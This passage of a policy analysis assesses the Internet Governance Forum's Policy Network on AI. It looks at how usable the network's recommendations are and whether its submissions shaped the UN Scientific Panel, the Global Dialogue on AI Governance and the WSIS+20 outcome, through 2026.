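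It is less specific about who should act. It assigns tasks to the UN and the IGF but makes no one responsible for the simulations, the data commons or the risk categories. Each would need a host, a budget and governments willing to take part.

### How usable are the recommendations?

The other tracks have the same weakness. The 2023 report contains 33 recommendations, and the summary part of the 2024 brief contains 27. By a strict count, about seven of these 60 specify who should carry them out, three in 2023 and four in 2024. A looser count would be higher, because readers can often guess that a recommendation is meant for governments.

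None of the 60 recommendations sets a deadline. The liability team called its proposals "immediate actions" but gave no dates, and the gender and race team asked for time-bound targets without suggesting any. Few recommendations include a way to measure success. An employer can check whether a joint committee has equal numbers of workers and managers, but it is much harder to tell when anyone has met the 2023 environment team's request to "reform multilateralism".

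Neither document sets out to review how governments and companies have implemented AI principles, which was the task set in the Addis Ababa message. The surveys of national policy mostly record which rules exist or are being prepared. The 2023 gender and race team came closest to a review when it described companies' internal ethics bodies as "underpowered", but gave no systematic evidence.

The network had already partly answered such criticism in the introduction to the 2023 report, where it explained that the text was not a comprehensive assessment and was meant to "start a conversation". This is a fair defence of gaps in coverage, especially since volunteers wrote the text to a short deadline, but it is a weaker defence of recommendations that don't name who should act on them, because no one in particular is expected to respond.

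### Severe risks from advanced AI

No track in 2023 or 2024 was devoted to severe risks, such as humans losing control of AI systems or someone using them to cause mass casualties. However, the 2023 interoperability team wrote that the world must avoid an "out-of-control race" in AI development and governance. The same phrase appears in the Future of Life Institute's March 2023 open letter, which called for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models. The team did not explain the danger of such a race, and none of its eight steps would directly slow one. It also reported the UN Secretary-General's support for an AI agency modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, without endorsing the idea.

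The team's first step covers emerging risks but focuses on problems already observed in practice. This focus is reasonable because observed harms come with evidence, countries can agree on them more easily, and many fall on the people the network wants to represent. But the approach fails for a harm that could be irreversible the first time it happens, because prevention has to begin before anyone has observed it.

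Severe risk appears only in passing in the 2024 chapters on liability and the environment. The environment team used "existential risks" in connection with surveillance, privacy violations and inequality, which is not its usual meaning. The liability team twice cited a paper by Gabriel Weil on tort law and catastrophic AI risk, but only to support the point that liability can adapt to new harms. Damages are limited in a catastrophe because a company cannot pay more than it owns. The team described an international convention on nuclear accidents that combines private liability, state guarantees and pooled industry funds. A similar scheme for AI could address this problem, but the team did not recommend one.

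## Has its input reached global decisions on AI?

Some of the network's requests later appeared in UN decisions, but there is no good evidence that the network caused this. Many other groups wanted most of the same things. The UN did not adopt the requests that would have tied its new AI bodies to the IGF.

### The decisions it tried to influence

In September 2024, UN member states adopted the Global Digital Compact, an annex to a broader agreement called the Pact for the Future. In it, they decided to create two bodies on AI. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 experts, who summarise existing research on AI's opportunities, risks and impacts in a yearly report. The Global Dialogue on AI Governance is a yearly meeting of up to two days, where governments, companies, researchers and civil society discuss how to govern AI. Neither body deals with military uses of AI.

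The Compact left the details open, and the General Assembly settled them on 26 August 2025 in resolution 79/325, *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025). The WSIS+20 review, which would also decide the IGF's mandate, ran separately and ended in December 2025.

The Internet Governance Forum's page on the network lists five submissions to UN processes between March 2024 and May 2026. The one on the Compact dates from August 2024, a month before adoption, when governments had probably settled most of the text. The submission on the Panel and the Dialogue is a better test of the network's influence, because the network sent it in early 2025, about half a year before the decision, and it answered questions about details that were still undecided.

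### The Panel and the Dialogue

Members of the network drafted the answers together and asked the MAG community for comments. The submission, which the Internet Governance Forum reprinted in its 2025 brief, compares with the resolution as follows:

| What the network asked for | What the General Assembly decided | Match? |
|---|---|---|
| Three-year terms for Panel members | Three-year terms | Yes |
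| About a third of members replaced each year | No rotation | No |
| An open call for nominations | A published open call with criteria | Yes |
| An independent multistakeholder committee to assess candidates | The Secretary-General recommends 40 people and the Assembly appoints them | No |
| Disclosure of conflicts of interest | Compulsory for candidates, and for members on an ongoing basis | Yes |
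| Two co-chairs chosen by the Panel | The Panel elects two, one from a developed and one from a developing country | Yes |
| Annual reports and short briefs | One annual report, with thematic briefs as needed | Yes |
| Public minutes, and consultation on drafts | No such requirement | No |
| A multistakeholder advisory committee for both bodies | None | No |
| The Panel's reports as a basis for the Dialogue | The Panel presents its annual report at the Dialogue | Yes |
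| A Dialogue built on the IGF, possibly meeting alongside it | Meetings alongside the AI for Good summit in Geneva (2026) and a UN science and technology forum in New York (2027) | No |
| A small dedicated secretariat that works with the IGF's | Support from existing UN staff and resources | No |
| An evaluation of the Panel during the review of the Compact | The Assembly may decide the future of both bodies at that review | Mostly |

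Seven of the 13 requests match at least roughly, though dividing them differently would change the count. The matches are weak evidence of influence, because open calls, conflict-of-interest rules and annual reports are normal features of an expert panel, and governments could easily have chosen them without reading the submission.

Some of the overlap between the network's requests and the resolution also comes from a shared source, the Compact. The network cited it when asking for a Dialogue that would support interoperability and for an evaluation of the Panel. Governments had already agreed to the Compact, so they were likely to draw on it when they wrote the resolution.

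The negotiations were long, and many people contributed. The fourth revision of the United Nations' draft *Terms of Reference and Modalities for the Establishment and Functioning* (2025) is dated 17 July. The United Nations attributes the final text to negotiations between governments and "broad consultations with diverse stakeholders". Good evidence of the network's influence would be a draft that changed to follow its advice, ideally with a negotiator's account of why it changed.

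The failed requests are more informative, because few groups outside the IGF had a reason to ask for a Dialogue derived from the IGF or for an advisory committee that closely resembled the Forum's own MAG. If governments had accepted either idea, that would have been fairly good evidence of influence by the network or its allies. The resolution contains neither idea and does not mention the IGF or the network. However, the network listed AI for Good among the platforms that the Dialogue could draw on, so the choice of Geneva was not entirely against its advice.

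Governments had an obvious reason to refuse an independent selection committee, which would have reduced their control over the Panel's membership. The network also weakened its own case by urging the UN to avoid new processes and keep costs down while proposing two new committees and a dedicated secretariat. The Assembly followed the call for restraint and told the Secretary-General to support both bodies within existing resources.

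The submission may still have strengthened a point that other groups were making, or helped to keep a good provision in the text. Neither effect would be visible in the resolution.

### WSIS+20 and the permanent Forum

In August 2025 the UN published a first draft of the WSIS+20 outcome that called for more training and research on AI, using resources the UN already had. That autumn, the network replied that it was "well placed and ready to serve as a hub" for this work. It pointed to the IGF's national and regional initiatives, its contacts with members of parliament, judges and young people, and its links with other UN agencies.

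Governments asked the Inter-Agency Working Group on AI, a group of UN organisations, rather than the Policy Network, to map the UN's existing training, find the gaps and fill them. They made the request in resolution 80/173, the UN General Assembly's *Outcome document of the high-level meeting of the General Assembly* (2025), adopted on 17 December. They also asked the group to set up a fellowship for government officials and research programmes, and to report to the first Global Dialogue.

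In the AI section, governments promised to use "existing United Nations and multi-stakeholder mechanisms" to build AI skills in developing countries. The network could reasonably call itself such a mechanism, but the sentence probably doesn't reflect the network's offer, because the UN General Assembly had used almost exactly the same sentence in its August resolution, before the network wrote its response.

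The same outcome document made the IGF a permanent forum of the United Nations, with a continuing secretariat. The network benefits from this decision, but its written response is not evidence that it influenced the decision, because the response dealt only with AI training and research. Global Partners Digital (2025), a digital rights organisation that followed the talks, reported that the EU and others supported a permanent Forum. Members of the G77, a coalition of developing countries, were concerned that governments and companies in the Global North increasingly shaped decisions that affected them. The final compromise included a dialogue among governments at the Forum, which other stakeholders can join.

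The UN General Assembly also welcomed the IGF's policy networks as a group and called on the Forum to reinforce its work between annual meetings. Most usefully for the network, the Assembly said that the Forum should report the results of that work to relevant UN bodies, and that those bodies should take the Forum's outcomes into account. This gives the network a recognised route to officials who previously had no particular reason to read its reports. However, the bodies do not have to reply or explain why they ignored a recommendation.

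The decision did not make the network permanent or settle the Forum's funding. The Assembly invited the Secretary-General to propose a way to fund the Forum sustainably. A 2026 paper on CircleID, a website about internet policy, quotes David Souter, a specialist in technology and development, as saying that permanence is an opportunity rather than a solution.

### The network examines its own role

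Early in 2025 the Internet Governance Forum announced that the network would continue working on interoperability, liability, the environment and labour, but that year's policy brief was about the network itself. The organisers wanted to address the review of the IGF's mandate and the implementation of the Compact, so they asked how the network should change to have the greatest impact.

The evidence came mainly from two open sessions and an online survey. The first session was a webinar on 3 June 2025, and the second took place on 25 June at the IGF's annual meeting in Lillestrøm, Norway. The survey ran from June to September and drew 24 responses, 20 of them from people already taking part in IGF activities. Members then discussed drafts at the working group's meetings.

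The survey is weak evidence for claims about the network's place in the world. Only four respondents came from outside the IGF, and the questions were mostly based on the assumption that the Forum had an important role. Respondents were asked about its "unique role" and how to maximise its impact, but not whether they had ever used one of the network's reports or whether another organisation could do the job better. The brief also gives no breakdown of the answers. Interviews with ten officials who had received the reports, ideally including some who had never opened one, would have been more informative.

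The Lillestrøm session was more substantive, though much of it concerned AI in general. According to Digital Watch's *Global AI Governance* (2025), William Bird of Media Monitoring Africa argued that companies take data from Africa and process it elsewhere with little local benefit. He wanted African states to act together and tax multinational technology companies. Mario Nobile, head of Italy's digital agency, suggested that the network build a repository of research and good practice for sectors such as health and manufacturing.

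Paloma Lara-Castro of Derechos Digitales argued for the Forum, saying that open platforms matter more as civil society loses space and finds centralised UN discussions harder to join. Germán López Ardila, who moderated the online discussion, asked how people could benefit from the UN's work on AI without its agencies producing conflicting rules. Several speakers worried about duplication between the UN, UNESCO, the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the G7 and the G20.

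The official session report records wide support for the network as a platform for global coordination. Some of the report's rapporteurs also helped write the network's talking points, so this is a friendly assessment.

The brief makes dozens of suggestions, including these four main proposals:

- **A permanent AI track.** The IGF would replace the yearly renewals with a year-round programme that has reliable resources.
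- **Regional leads.** In a 2026 pilot, two active members from each region would join the working group and be responsible for bringing in more people from their area.
- **A hub for the IGF's work on AI.** The network would consult the Forum's other groups, keep track of their projects and hold a yearly online session where they present their findings.
- **A sounding board for other forums.** Bodies such as the G7, the G20 and the OECD could test early ideas on a varied group of people before turning them into international rules.

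The first three are within the IGF's power if it can find the money and the volunteers, but the sounding board requires the G7 or the OECD to want one. The brief gives no example of a forum that had asked for one.

Members also disagreed about the hub. At the June webinar, one participant wanted the network to stop being a separate group and become a venue where others coordinate. Under the final text, the network would connect the IGF's AI projects but avoid becoming "a bureaucratic coordination layer", and it would continue its own policy work. The brief lists 11 possible topics for that work, from education and health to quantum computing, without ranking them.

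The network also tried to make its members better advocates. PNAI's *Multistakeholder Working Group Meeting I in 2025* (2025) reports that participants at the year's first working group meeting proposed a liaison to the Panel and the Dialogue, as well as talking points for international meetings. Volunteers then wrote the talking points and compiled a list of relevant forums. These are sensible tools for a group with no budget. But the brief does not report anyone using them at a meeting, and it describes sharing the results of such participation as a possible next step. Without those results, the network cannot tell which forums are worth its members' time.

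### The first Global Dialogue

On 7 May 2026, the network sent the UN its views on the first Dialogue. It wanted the meeting to concentrate on turning principles into audits, procurement rules, training and oversight. In the submission, which the Internet Governance Forum published, the network proposed working groups to produce model guidelines and audit tools, and exercises to test governance frameworks on realistic cases such as a cross-border incident. It also called for "red lines" against practices such as social scoring, in which authorities or companies rate people by their behaviour.

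In early 2025 the network wanted the Dialogue to grow out of the IGF. After governments decided otherwise, it scaled back its ambitions and asked for stronger links between the Dialogue and the IGF. It also offered the IGF's groups as "observatories" that could report on how AI rules work in different countries.

The Dialogue took place in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. Delegations from 163 countries attended, according to the United Nations' *Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, and the Scientific Panel presented its preliminary report. According to IISD, a research institute that reports on UN meetings, the Panel warned that current safeguards cannot keep pace with the growth of AI.

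The two co-chairs, from El Salvador and Estonia, then wrote a summary. An abstract in the UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* lists four areas where they saw views converging: AI's promise and its wider implications, the divides between countries, human rights, and international cooperation. Parts of the summary are close to the network's submission. The co-chairs wrote that countries need to build capacity, not only gain access to AI, and the network had made the same point about computing power and data. Both also favoured interoperable rules and better coordination of existing initiatives. The co-chairs gave special attention to protecting children, which the network had not mentioned.

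Attribution is difficult here too. The OECD (2026) also asked the Dialogue to build on existing work and promote interoperability. CCG, a research centre in Delhi, and GNI, an international coalition on digital rights, sent a joint submission on the same day as the network (CCG and GNI, 2026). They asked for coordination with the AI summits, the OECD, the IGF and the WSIS Forum, all of which the network had also listed. CCG had also had a representative in the network's working group in 2024. Because the same people and ideas circulate among several organisations, nobody can say which submission a co-chair had in mind, and the co-chairs may have relied mostly on what they heard in the room.

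The summary is also not a decision. The next meeting, in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027, matters more because its co-chairs must hold consultations in which governments try to agree on "common understandings" about priorities for AI governance. These understandings will inform the review of the Compact. A submission to the consultations could affect a text that governments negotiate.

### A smaller programme and the Nairobi meeting

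The IGF was meanwhile reorganising its own work. Its secretariat told the MAG that it could realistically support only four activities in 2026, according to an IGF meeting summary. The MAG reviewed more than 60 proposals and chose policy networks on AI, cybersecurity, digital inclusion and open digital infrastructure. Its members also broadly supported merging policy networks with Best Practice Forums, which collect practical experience. The IGF announced the four chosen networks shortly before the MAG met in Nairobi from 24 to 26 June.

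The network survived in such a small programme, which is good evidence that people inside the IGF value it. But the MAG approved it for the 2026 cycle rather than creating the permanent track the brief had proposed. The IGF's official summary of the Nairobi meeting (2026) lists the network's co-facilitators but no regional leads.

The MAG launched the networks less than two weeks before the Dialogue, the UN's first global meeting on AI governance, opened in Geneva. The AI network therefore had a submission to present there but no programme of work for the year to support it.

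Kenya will host the next annual IGF in Nairobi from 14 to 18 December 2026. The theme is "Governing the Internet in the Age of Intelligence: Our Shared Responsibility", according to APC (2026), an international network of digital rights groups. Since the theme of the whole event refers to AI, the hub that the Policy Network proposed would have plenty to coordinate. The schedule that the IGF (2026) published on 5 December has 359 sessions. The MAG agreed to try "Policy Labs", interactive sessions that look for solutions to problems raised by new technologies, and strongly supported a Government Dialogue that would remain part of the wider multistakeholder meeting.

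### Another layer of talk?

Outside readers have made some use of the network's work, as in the T20 footnote on interoperability, Citizen Digital's coverage of the liability task force, and CADE's *Policy Network on Artificial Intelligence calls for implementation-focused UN AI governance process*, which summarised the May 2026 submission for people who follow digital policy. These examples show that the texts reach some of their intended readers, but none shows a government or a UN body changing a decision.

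This record supports a common objection to the IGF, that a forum without the power to decide only adds more talk. The objection is stronger for AI now than it was in 2022, because the UN has since set up its own Panel and Dialogue alongside the OECD, UNESCO, the G7 and the AI summits. Each new forum asks for submissions, and organisations with few staff have to choose which to answer.

The network replies in the 2025 brief that policy networks influence decisions by creating a common understanding that informs the people who make them. Afnic, which manages France's internet domain, makes a similar argument for the IGF as a whole and values it as a place for informal understanding where no single actor dominates. This could well be true, since officials often pick up ideas from discussions they never cite. But a forum with no influence could make the same argument, so the claim needs support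 from people who can say what they learned and how they used it.

The other half of the reply is that the network includes people whom state-led forums leave out. Since the Dialogue, however, the network can no longer argue that the UN lacks a place where civil society and governments discuss AI together. More than 1,000 organisations from outside government took part in Geneva, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published*. *The UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (Aneja and Gupta, 2026) describes the meeting as a rare opportunity at a time when such openings are disappearing.

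The network can still give people who cannot get to Geneva or New York a way to contribute. A two-day annual meeting favours organisations that can pay for flights and obtain visas, while anyone with a usable internet connection can join the network's calls and help draft a text over several months. This benefits small organisations in countries such as Malawi or Bolivia, provided that someone at the UN reads the text.
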